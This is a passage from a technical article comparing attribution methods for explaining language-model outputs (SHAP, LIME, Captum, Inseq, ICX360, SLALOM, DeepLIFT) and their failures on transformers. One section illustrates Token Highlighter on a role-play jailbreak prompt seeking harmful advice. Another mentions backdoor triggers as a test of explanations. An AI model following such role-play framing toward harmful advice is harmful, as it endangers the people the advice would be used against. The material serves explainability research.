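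For one token, we could use its logit, the raw score that the model computes before softmax. But logits and probabilities can give opposite explanations. Suppose a model can answer only "Paris" or "Lyon", with logits of 5 and 4. If removing a sentence changes them to 3 and 1, the logit for "Paris" falls by 2, so the sentence seems to support that answer. However, the logit for "Lyon" falls by 3, so the probability of "Paris" rises from 73% to 88%, and by that measure the sentence counted against "Paris".

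A tool can score a fixed answer by adding up its tokens' log probabilities, as Captum does, or by averaging them. Either way, the score depends on the answer's exact wording. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to reply in a full sentence and a notice with a museum's opening hours, and the model answers "The museum closes at 6 pm." Without the instruction, it would reply "6 pm". Without the notice, it would guess "The museum closes at 5 pm."

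Suppose removing the instruction lowers the probability of the first word, "The", from 0.98 to 0.02. That reduces the log probability of the answer by 3.9. If removing the notice lowers the probability of "6" from 0.99 to 0.20, the reduction is 1.6. The instruction gets a much higher score, even though the notice is the reason the answer is right.

Comparing newly written answers gives different results again. If the answers are compared for factual agreement, the notice would get most of the credit, since the answer without it is false. If they are compared for general similarity, the notice might get almost none, because "closes at 5 pm" and "closes at 6 pm" are nearly the same sentence. None of these scores is wrong, but they explain different things (the wording, the facts and the overall resemblance), and a user who sees only highlighted text may not know which one is being explained.

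Even with one kind of target, it matters how much of the answer the user selects. Miglani and colleagues scored Dave's profile for three words in the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They describe the scores as effects on the probability, but one is above 1, so they must be changes in log probability, Captum's default. Log probabilities can be added, which gives the last column here (the sums use the unrounded scores and leave out "playing", "and" and the punctuation):

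| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Palm Coast has the largest effect on "golfing", where a score of 1.08 multiplies the probability by about 2.9. Its scores almost cancel out when added up over the three words, and "lawyer" becomes the most important feature by far. The scores for "hiking" apply only to an answer that already begins with golf, so they don't show how Palm Coast affects the chance of hiking being the first choice.

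### A score for every generated token

SHAP's adaptations for generated text mostly score each token separately. Its teacher-forcing wrapper returns the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of every token in a fixed answer, where $p$ is the token's probability. The top-k wrapper returns log-odds for the most likely next tokens, ten by default, or for tokens the user chooses. SHAP's *API Reference* also lists a text-generation wrapper, which has the model write the answer.

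These wrappers give the explainer the numbers it needs and let the user ask about an answer that the model didn't generate. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* fills a blank in "I know many people who are..." with different nationalities and scores how they affect the word "vodka" in a fixed reply. This is a simple way to look for stereotypes. But a 200-token answer has 200 sets of scores, and the user has to choose one set or combine them.

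The basic output of Inseq, a library for models that generate sequences, is a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input $i$ for generated token $j$ (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023). The inputs can include the part of the answer that the model has already written. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, that makes 200,000 scores for the prompt and 19,900 for earlier parts of the answer.

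The earlier tokens can matter a great deal. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch, and it wrote "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which uses a masculine noun for the teacher and changes "her" to "his". For "zijn", the scores of the English words total 0.44, and those of the Dutch words already written total 0.37. "Teacher" scores only 0.03, compared with 0.13 for "leraar" ("male teacher"). An explanation limited to the English sentence would leave out the model's choice of noun, which probably contributed to the mistake.

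They tested this by replacing "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", which raised the probability of "haar" ("her") by 0.20. This is better evidence than the original scores, which measure only the size of each input's effect. The English word "her" had the highest score for "his", at 0.21, but it could have been making that mistake less likely.

Inseq also lets the user explain the difference between two outputs, such as why a model wrote "he" instead of "she". Sarti and colleagues tried this with 49 occupations in Turkish, whose pronoun "o" has no gender. The translation model chose "she" only five times. The probability of its chosen pronoun had almost no correlation (0.01) with how far the US workforce in each occupation departs from an even gender split. The difference between the probabilities of "she" and "he" had a correlation of −0.44 with the percentage of women in the occupation.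 The two correlations use different workforce statistics, so we can't attribute the whole change to comparing the pronouns, but a question about bias between two pronouns still calls for a comparison of both.

Inseq can make the matrix of scores easier to read by merging the scores for pieces of words, or for all the words in a sentence. It can't identify which parts of the answer matter to the user, and it needs access to the model itself, so it can't explain the output of a service that only returns text.

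### How much the target changes the scores

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to turn an answer into a number. One is the log probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens. The other five compare the original answer with a new one generated by the model, using measures such as the similarity of the two texts' embeddings or whether one text logically follows from the other.

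They ranked the parts of news articles by their effect on summaries, and the parts of encyclopedia passages by their effect on answers to questions. The rankings based on log probability clearly differed from the rest. Even the rankings from two measures that need only text, BERTScore and one based on a summarization model, had a correlation of just 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the questions. A user who switched between these two measures would often see the same main passages highlighted, but in a different order.

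To compare explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text and measured how much the answer changed. Explanations generally did best when the test used the same measure that had produced them. Explanations based on log probability also did well on tests that used other measures, so the researchers recommend log probability whenever it is available.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more thought BERTScore explained the summaries better than log probability did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that users may sometimes lose nothing by having only the generated text. This seems too optimistic, since the participants couldn't see how the model computed the summary. They may have preferred explanations that highlighted passages with a similar meaning, whether or not the model relied on them.

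SHAP's rugby example shows how large the difference can be for a single word. The summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies says", and SHAP explains the word "New" in two ways. One uses the summarization model's own log-odds. The other treats the model as a service that returns only text. It has the model summarize each altered article, gives that summary to a second model, and asks how likely the second model would be to write the original summary. (In the example, the second model is another use of the same one.)

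| Text segment | Model's own log-odds | Log-odds from the second step |
|---|---|---|
| "succeeding deposed David Pickering..." | 1.057 | 0.263 |
| "WRU chairman on Tuesday 21 October" | 0.827 | 0.114 |
| Players who moved to a French club | 0.014 in total, over two segments | 0.332 |

The explanation from the model's own log-odds is easy to understand, because a chairman who has just succeeded someone is new. With text only, the highest score goes to a sentence about players changing clubs, which has no obvious connection to the word. Part of the difference could come from how SHAP hid the text, since it specifies the placeholder only for the text-only version. Either way, the text-only scores include the behaviour of a second model, and a user could easily mistake them for an explanation of the first.

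### Checking explanations by deleting more words

Explainers disagree, so a way to choose between them would help. The library *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) compares explainers for text classifiers by running several on the same input and testing the results. One example is the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment model gives a 92% chance of being positive. SHAP gives each "great" a score of 0.35 and "nap" a score of about zero. LIME gives the second "great" −0.24 and "nap" 0.17, which means it treats that "great" as evidence against a positive label and "nap" as evidence for one.

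To test an explanation, ferret deletes the tokens that it ranks highest and measures how far the probability falls:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

Here $r$ is the set of deleted tokens. The software repeats this for 10% to 100% of the tokens with positive scores, in steps of 10%, and averages the results. It also measures how far the probability falls when only the top tokens remain, where a smaller drop is better. SHAP does much better than LIME on both tests, scoring 0.41 against 0.01 on the first and 0.09 against 0.53 on the second. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on "great", whatever the context.

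That is a plausible diagnosis, and a user who had run only LIME would have missed it. But the tests have the same weakness as the explanations. They run the classifier on fragments such as "movie for a nap!" and treat its outputs as the truth about the original sentence. The tests therefore favor explainers that measure how the output changes when words are removed, even if the model processes complete sentences differently.

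A third test in ferret compares each explanation with the effect of deleting one token at a time. A version of integrated gradients does best on this test, with a correlation of 0.52, but gets the worst possible result, 1.00, when only its top tokens remain. Users therefore still have to decide which test to trust. Because ferret covers only classifiers, it also does not address the problem of choosing which output to explain when a model generates text.

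### When only text comes back

Many people use language models through an API, a service that accepts a prompt over the internet and returns an answer. They can't compute gradients or read activations, but they can remove parts of the prompt and see how the answer changes, which is one of the few ways they have to explain it. They could also ask the model to explain itself, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite studies that found such explanations unstable and uneven in quality.

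IBM Research's ICX360, which is separate from the older AI Explainability 360, explains generated text in terms of the prompt. In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) divide what was once called black-box access into two levels. Some services return only text, while others also return the token probabilities that a method needs to score a fixed answer. A short list of the most likely tokens may not be enough, because removing an important passage from the prompt can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list.

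ICX360's main method, MExGen, comes from work by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. It first scores whole sentences or paragraphs, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words. It can use log probabilities or compare new answers, so it works at both levels of access. One version, C-LIME, also reduces the problem of unnatural text by hiding at most three units at a time. Standard LIME hides about half the units in an average sample, or ten sentences of a 20-sentence article. C-LIME uses about ten altered prompts for each unit, or 200 for this article.

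The approach can find connections that a word search would miss. When a model summarized a news report about workers finding a skull beside the M54, it wrote that the skull was on "a motorway". MExGen linked that phrase to "M54", although the word "motorway" didn't appear in the report. In the test that removed high-scoring text, C-LIME beat SHAP's partition explainer for all five combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. For news summaries from the same dataset, C-LIME scored 14.7 against SHAP's 10.7 with a small model, and 21.3 against 20.0 with a model of 20 billion parameters. The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and this test also gives the model incomplete text.

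MExGen deletes text by default, so it still has trouble with words like "not". Another method in ICX360, CELL, has a second language model write replacements and looks for a small change to the prompt that produces a notably different answer. In IBM's example, the prompt "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" gets the answer "Airline". CELL changes "way" to "price", and the answer becomes "$1,099". The search took only ten calls to the model, and the result is close to normal English. But the new prompt asks a different question, so the changed answer does little to explain why the model recommended flying.

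The third method, Token Highlighter, needs the model's gradients. It scores token $i$ by the length of a gradient,

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. This avoids removing anything, but a length can't be negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. Wei and colleagues use it on a prompt that tries to get harmful advice by describing a warrior training recruits. They ask which sentences affect the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The direct request for ways to cause physical harm scores 0.19, and the other two sentences score 0.15 and 0.14. The request comes first, but not by enough to show that the rest of the story was unimportant.

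Like earlier toolkit makers, Wei and colleagues include a comparison table in which their own toolkit, ICX360, has every feature. The table lists Captum as unable to score meaningful units of text or explain a full answer. But Miglani and colleagues document both abilities, and Wei and colleagues say elsewhere that Captum computes the log probability of the whole output. ICX360's clearer advantage over Captum is that it also works when the service returns only text.

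Explanations through an API are most convincing when the prompt already consists of separate parts. Suppose a company's assistant answers a customer's question using five retrieved documents and gives the wrong refund period. The company can remove whole documents and still have a normal prompt with no broken sentences, and testing five features takes few calls. If the wrong period disappears whenever one particular document is removed and returns when it is restored, the company has good reason to check that document. Comparing the refund period in each answer works better here than comparing the overall text, because a text comparison may treat "within 14 days" and "within 30 days" as nearly identical.

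## Can one score per token describe a transformer?

Once a user has chosen the features, their replacements and the output, LIME and SHAP describe the model as a sum with one score per token. This suits the logistic loan model, where each condition an applicant meets adds a fixed amount to $z$. A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages, so the effect of adding or removing a token depends on the other tokens.

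### Sums and averages

Take a tiny model that averages the values of the tokens in a text, where token $a$ has a value of 2 and token $b$ has a value of 0. An additive model that is right about each token on its own goes wrong as soon as there are two:

| Text | Average | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| [a] | 2 | 2 |
| [b] | 0 | 0 |
| [a, b] | 1 | 2 |
| [a, a] | 2 | 4 |

The additive model still fails if we give it a constant and a separate score for each token at each position. Adding a second $a$ to [a] leaves the output at 2, so $a$ must score 0 in second position. $b$ must also score 0 there, because [b] and [b, b] both give 0. The additive model therefore gives 2 for [a, b], the same as for [a], but the actual output is 1.

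Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove a similar result for whole transformers. Their proof uses texts that repeat a single token. In the first layer, all $k$ copies have the same value vector $v$, and softmax gives each a weight of $1/k$, so the attention output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

for any $k$. The rest of the layer receives the same numbers for one copy as for ten, so it returns the same result. Every position then holds the same vector again, and the argument repeats for the next layer. It also works for models that generate text, where each position averages only over the tokens so far, since those are identical too. An additive model, by contrast, must change its output whenever it adds a token with a non-zero score. The only additive functions such a transformer can represent are constants and functions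 of the first token alone.

The proof requires an exact match on every text up to the model's maximum length, which must be at least two tokens. It also leaves out position information and treats BERT's special start token as an ordinary token. These omissions matter because either feature could let a model distinguish one copy of a token from ten. For example, if a start token gets the same attention as each of $k$ copies, the copies have a combined weight of $k/(k+1)$, which is 1/2 for one copy and 10/11 for ten.

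Leemann and colleagues argue that position information makes little difference in practice, because a feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. This argument seems too strong. If attention is spread equally over $n$ tokens and a start token, one entry of the attention output can hold the sum of the tokens' scores divided by $n+1$, and another can hold $1/(n+1)$. The feed-forward layer then only has to divide the first by the second, which a wide enough layer can approximate for texts of limited length without memorising them. A real transformer could therefore come close to an additive model, but only experiments can show whether trained transformers do.

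### Training a transformer on a sum

Leemann and colleagues generated random sequences from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". The weights in a sequence added up to the log-odds of a positive label. The researchers trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these sequences, with the usual position information, and tested them on "perfect" repeated several times. The correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with each copy. Fully connected networks came fairly close to this increase, but the transformers' outputs barely changed, and adding layers didn't help.

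The test was a harsh one, since the training sequences averaged 15 words and practically never consisted of one repeated word. The transformers may have been closer to a sum on more typical sequences. Still, a four-layer BERT behaved much like an average on short ones:

| Text | BERT's log-odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

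An additive model that matches the first four rows predicts −2.6 for the last row, because "perfect" has to score 0 in second position. Averaging the values of the two words gives −0.05.

Leemann and colleagues also applied SHAP to the repeated words. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores for "perfect" were above 1.5 in short sequences and below it in long ones. They present this as a failure to recover the true weights, but the transformers had not learned those weights. If a model returns 2.5 for any number of copies and 0 for an empty text, the Shapley value of each copy is 2.5 with one copy and 0.25 with ten. These scores would mislead a scientist who wanted to learn the rule behind the data, but they correctly divide the model's output.

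### A value and an importance

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. The value $v$ is the log-odds for a text that contains only that token. The importance $s$ determines how much weight the token gets when there are others:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

With equal importances, SLALOM gives 1 for [a, b]. If $a$'s importance is 1.1 higher, $a$ gets three quarters of the weight and the output is 1.5. In one movie review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so it seemed positive on its own but almost any other word could override it, which a single score close to zero would not show.

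If a model has exactly this form, running it once on each of $V$ tokens and on $V-1$ pairs is enough to find all the scores. That procedure is numerically unstable, so the software fits the scores to a larger sample of outputs. A fast version runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text. A more accurate version runs it on the full text with up to five tokens deleted.

SLALOM is still far simpler than a transformer. It ignores word order, and its output is a weighted average of its tokens' values, so it can never fall outside their range. Suppose a classifier returns 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "not good". SLALOM can't reproduce these scores with any choice of importances, because a weighted average of 2 and −0.5 is never below −0.5. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

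On the ten-word data, SLALOM matched the transformers' outputs better than a linear model did for all 12 combinations of architecture and depth, but the size of the improvement varied. For a two-layer BERT, the mean squared error fell from 0.284 to 0.099, but for a two-layer GPT-2 it fell only from 0.248 to 0.222. GPT-2 is closer than BERT to current chat models because it generates text one token at a time.

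The main test on real reviews removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers. Some of this advantage may come from the samples used to fit SLALOM rather than from its formula. SLALOM was fitted to texts with up to five tokens missing, which resemble the test texts, while LIME normally hides about half the text.

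The two scores can also help find a model's weaknesses. In a BERT model for movie reviews, words such as "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised" had high importance and strongly negative values. Leemann and colleagues changed the model's verdict on a review from positive to negative with four small edits, including adding some of these words, that left the review's meaning essentially the same.

Most of these experiments used classifiers with 124 million parameters or fewer. Leemann and colleagues also tried SLALOM on BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters that they trained to classify restaurant reviews. The scores picked out the words that people had marked as relevant fairly well, but this agreement doesn't show that the model relied on those words.

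### What Shapley values still guarantee

Shapley values add up to the output minus the baseline output for any model, as a defender of SHAP can point out. In the averaging model, if an empty text has an output of 0, the Shapley values for [a, b] are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. Token $b$ gets a negative score because adding it to $a$ lowers the average. For [a, a], each copy scores 1, and the total is 2.

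These scores can mislead when used to predict the model's output for a different input. Scores of 1 and 1 suggest that removing a token from [a, a] would lower the output from 2 to 1, but it stays at 2. The even split hides an interaction, as it did in the earlier three-variable example. Leemann and colleagues' result therefore limits how well the scores can predict other outputs, but the scores still sum correctly for the original text.

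The result also only rules out a single additive formula for all texts, while LIME and SHAP calculate new scores for each text. In a long text, a sum can be a good approximation if few tokens are missing. Suppose a text has 50 copies each of $a$ and $b$, so its average is 1. Removing one $b$ raises the output by about 0.01. Adding up ten such effects predicts 1.10, and the actual output is 1.11. For 40 deletions, the prediction is 1.40 but the output is 1.67. This is another reason to hide only a few units at a time, as IBM's C-LIME does.

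### Different models with the same score

Unreliable predictions are not unique to transformers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods that have two properties:

- A method is complete if it has the local accuracy that Lundberg and Lee require, written here as $\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-E[f(X)]$.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own curve.

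SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such scores may reveal nothing about how the output would respond to a change in a feature. A small example shows why. Suppose two loan models use only income, on a scale from −1 to 1 where every income is equally common in the background data:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=\begin{cases}1+3x & \text{if } x<0\\ 1-x & \text{if } x\ge 0\end{cases}$$

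Both models have an average output of 0 and return 0.5 for an applicant with an income of 0.5, so income gets a score of 0.5 in each. But raising the income to 0.6 increases the output of $f_1$ to 0.6 and reduces that of $f_2$ to 0.4, so you can't tell from the score whether a higher income would help.

The theorem covers any two ways in which the output might respond near an input, such as rising or falling. For any score, there are models of both kinds that receive it. Suppose a user starts from the assumption that the output rises and rejects it for some scores. The specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the assumption when it is true, and the sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when it is false. The theorem states that

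$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a coin flip, where both are 1/2.

Three conditions have to hold. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must include ones that behave in the specified way within that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, so scores for linear models remain informative.

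This worst-case result means that a SHAP score can't support a conclusion without further knowledge of the model, though the score isn't necessarily misleading for every network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

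In a 2021 study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

The experiments didn't include language models, and the theorem needs some adjustment for text because a word like "good" can't be increased slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few discrete values, which would cover replacing a word with any of thousands of others. If a word can only be present or absent, the user can delete it and run the model again.

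More generally, they recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model about it directly. This can take many runs when there are many possible changes. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. But for a question such as "Would the answer change without this document?", two runs may be enough if the model's output isn't random.

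### Deleting and inserting tokens

We can check an explanation of a linear model against the model's weights. A transformer's parameters don't give a true contribution for each token, so researchers usually test explanations by changing the input, as the ferret library does.

Ferret's comprehensiveness score is one kind of deletion test. An insertion test instead adds the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the output approaches its original value. Leemann and colleagues report average results on both tests for three transformers that classify movie reviews:

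| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.032 |
| SLALOM (accurate version) | 0.866 | 0.032 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.502 |
| Gradients | 0.156 | 0.537 |

SHAP tied with SLALOM on these tests, although SLALOM was much better at predicting the size of each change. The tests use only the ranking of the tokens by score, so multiplying the highest score by ten would make no difference. For restaurant reviews, SHAP was clearly ahead on deletion, at 0.854 to SLALOM's 0.687.

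The SLALOM results in the table use a flawed formula to convert SLALOM's two scores into one. Slightly reducing a token's presence changes the output in proportion to $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$, where $F$ is the output for the whole text. Leemann and colleagues drop $F$ because it is the same for every token, and rank tokens by $v_i e^{s_i}$. But the term they drop is $\alpha_i F$, which differs between tokens. In [a, b], their formula gives $b$ a score of zero, even though adding $b$ halves the output.

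Deletion tests rely on unnatural text, and they can also misjudge explanations when the input repeats information. Removing just one token from [a, a] has no effect on the output, so whichever token an explanation ranks first will seem irrelevant.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the deletion test, LIME scored 0.875 for BERT but only 0.479 for GPT-2. The methods also disagree about individual words. Leemann and colleagues compared each method's rankings with those of a simple classifier based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. For DistilBERT, the correlation was 0.69 for LIME, 0.62 for SHAP and −0.13 for integrated gradients. For GPT-2, it was 0.21 for LIME and 0.56 for SHAP. These gaps are too wide for the methods to be interchangeable, but a high correlation doesn't show that a method is right, because a transformer may use words differently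 from the simple classifier.

### One measure, four results

A measure called infidelity uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the change that the explanation predicts with the change in the model's output:

$$E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which changes the test makes. In [a, a], the Shapley values predict a drop of 1 when the test removes one token, but the real drop is 0, so the squared error is 1. When the test removes both tokens, the predicted and real drops are both 2, so the error is 0. The same explanation can therefore have an infidelity anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how often the test removes both tokens.

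This is a practical problem, as Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found in a 2023 review of 17 toolkits that can evaluate explanations. They took one image of a handwritten digit, explained a network's prediction with three methods, and calculated infidelity using four implementations with their default settings:

| Implementation | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
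|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the default ways of changing the image. All four implementations rank the methods in the same order, though with a single image we can't tell how often that would happen. The sizes of the gaps vary widely, with saliency's infidelity 216 times that of integrated gradients in Quantus but only 1.3 times in Captum. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values from different toolkits and ask researchers to report the version and settings they used.

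Toolkits that produce explanations usually offer few ways to test them. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faithfulness measures in Quantus, a library made for evaluation, compared with two in AI Explainability 360 and one in Captum. Many of the measures were designed for images. To run a deletion test from Quantus on tables, Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each row so the software would treat its columns as pixels.

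When Le and colleagues reviewed toolkits, they counted 16 measures of correctness for feature scores on images and 14 on tables, but only three on text.

### Tests with a known mechanism

A more convincing test would use a model with a known behaviour. One of the image toolkits in Le and colleagues' review does this with backdoors. A developer trains a classifier to return a certain label whenever a small mark appears in an image, so a good explanation of that label should highlight the mark. The equivalent for a language model would be a trigger phrase that produces a fixed reply.

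Leemann and colleagues did something similar by training transformers on data generated from a SLALOM formula. When they fitted SLALOM to a two-layer DistilBERT, SLALOM's outputs matched the original formula almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00003. But the test favored SLALOM, because transformers can easily learn its formula. As the ten-word experiment shows, a model may also learn something other than the rule in its training data, so researchers would have to confirm that it follows the rule before using it to judge an explanation.

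Recent comparisons on language models mostly measure how outputs change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four faithfulness tests to explanations from six models, but uses only seven prompts. According to the paper, the size of one of its measures depends on the scale of the output and the strength of the changes, so the results are easiest to interpret within a single setup.

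*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head when scoring earlier text. The paper cites earlier work in which averaging the attention weights was almost as effective as fitting a surrogate for some language models, but not for others. A developer who validates a method on one model therefore can't assume that it will work on another. Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, or roughly 16 Kernel SHAP explanations of a 1,000-token prompt with the default number of samples, if the texts are of similar length.

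The test that comes closest to having a known mechanism uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Researchers had already found attention heads in GPT-2 that respond to the repeated name and make the model less likely to write "John" again. A name in the prompt usually makes the model more likely to repeat it, but the second "John" also activates these heads, so a good explanation should give it less credit than the first "John" for the answer "John".

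*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares several attribution methods on such sentences and on control sentences in which a third name replaces the second "John". All the methods gave the second "John" less credit than the first, and less than the third name received for its own repetition in the controls. With the paper's own method, the gap between the two mentions appeared in all five sizes of the Pythia language model tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In three of the five, the second mention had a negative score, meaning it made "John" less likely. The known mechanism predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, so the test can't show which method's scores are most accurate.

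## Why do the explainers for neural networks fail on transformer layers?

SHAP's DeepExplainer and several of Captum's methods use a network's internal values, so they don't need thousands of model runs. They start at the output and pass credit back one layer at a time to the input. This requires a correct rule for every kind of operation on the way. The original rules suit weighted sums and functions of a single number, but attention also multiplies activations by each other and divides a fixed amount of weight among tokens.

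### Passing credit backwards

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which explains why a network's output differs from its output on a baseline input. The software runs the network on both inputs and records how much each activation changes. If $\Delta t$ is the change in the output and $C_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, the contributions have to satisfy

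$$\sum_i C_i=\Delta t$$

Dividing a contribution by the change in its input gives a multiplier, $m_i=C_i/\Delta x_i$. Multipliers combine across layers like derivatives, so one backward pass computes them all. In a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight. For a function of one number, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the change in output divided by the change in input.

The advantage over ordinary gradients is clearest when a network has stopped responding to its inputs. Take

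$$y=1-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, but both gradients at (1, 1) are zero, because a small change in either input has no effect there. With DeepLIFT, the value inside the maximum falls from 1 to −1 and the maximum falls from 1 to 0, which gives a multiplier of 1/2. The weights before and after it are both −1, so each input ends up with a multiplier of 1/2 and a contribution of 1/2.

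Deep SHAP, the method behind DeepExplainer, averages DeepLIFT's scores over several baselines. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), these averages approximate Shapley values. The approximation can be poor even in a very small network, such as one that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule credits the whole output of 2 to the second input, while the Shapley values are 1 each. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed another rule, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit evenly in this case.

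"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits and DNA sequences, using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image or sequence. The paper came out about two months before the transformer, so it has no rules for attention.

### Layers missing from the table

PyTorch can calculate gradients, which are the correct multipliers for weighted sums. DeepLIFT software therefore only has to replace the gradient at non-linear layers, which it usually finds by looking up each layer's type in a table. According to *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a Python library for DNA models, the library treats any layer that isn't in its table as linear and keeps that layer's ordinary gradient. Captum uses a similar table.

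This goes wrong as soon as a network multiplies two activations. Suppose $y=ab$ and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for $a$ is $b$, which is 1, and the gradient for $b$ is also 1. Each input therefore gets a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, although the output has changed by only 1. For any baseline, the total is

$$b\,\Delta a+a\,\Delta b=\Delta y+\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The extra term is zero if only one of the two numbers differs between the input and the baseline, so multiplying by a layer's learned weights, which stay the same, causes no trouble. In attention, both numbers change when the layer multiplies queries by keys, and again when it multiplies the attention weights by the values. The feed-forward layers of some models, including Llama 2, also multiply two activations.

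Adding an attention layer to the table may not be simple, because a model's code often multiplies queries and keys directly instead of using a separate layer. Many models also call softmax as a function, which a table that lists only the softmax layer would not cover.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how large the error from a missing layer can be. The model in the test was a convolutional network, not a transformer. It predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds to a stretch of 2,114 DNA letters. One of its outputs consists of 1,000 logits, which the test reduced to a single number by multiplying each logit by its softmax probability and adding up the results. With 20 shuffled sequences as baselines, the contributions missed the true change in the output by between 0.66 and 1.40. After the layer that multiplies logits by their probabilities had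 an entry in the table, the errors were mostly around $10^{-7}$, which is ordinary rounding error.

The wrong scores looked convincing. For a shortened version of the sequence that GATA2 binds to, they still highlighted the binding site, although the corrected scores didn't and the model's prediction showed little sign of binding there. Captum gave the same wrong scores for the full binding sequence, and the tested version printed no warning that the total was off. Adding the layer required editing a table inside Captum's code.

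Toolkits add and change layers between releases, so checking the total is safer than relying on a list of supported layers. tangermeme checks it automatically, and its documentation suggests that errors regularly above 0.01 point to a missing layer, while GPU rounding usually causes errors below 0.001. Captum can return the error on request, but in the same test it reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct scores, because it ran the check after a correction for DNA letters that changes the total.

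### A correct total with the wrong credit

Individual attribution scores can be wrong even when their total is right. tangermeme's standard function for a non-linear layer divides the change in each output by the change in the input at the same position. This works when each output depends only on that input, but each softmax output depends on every input.

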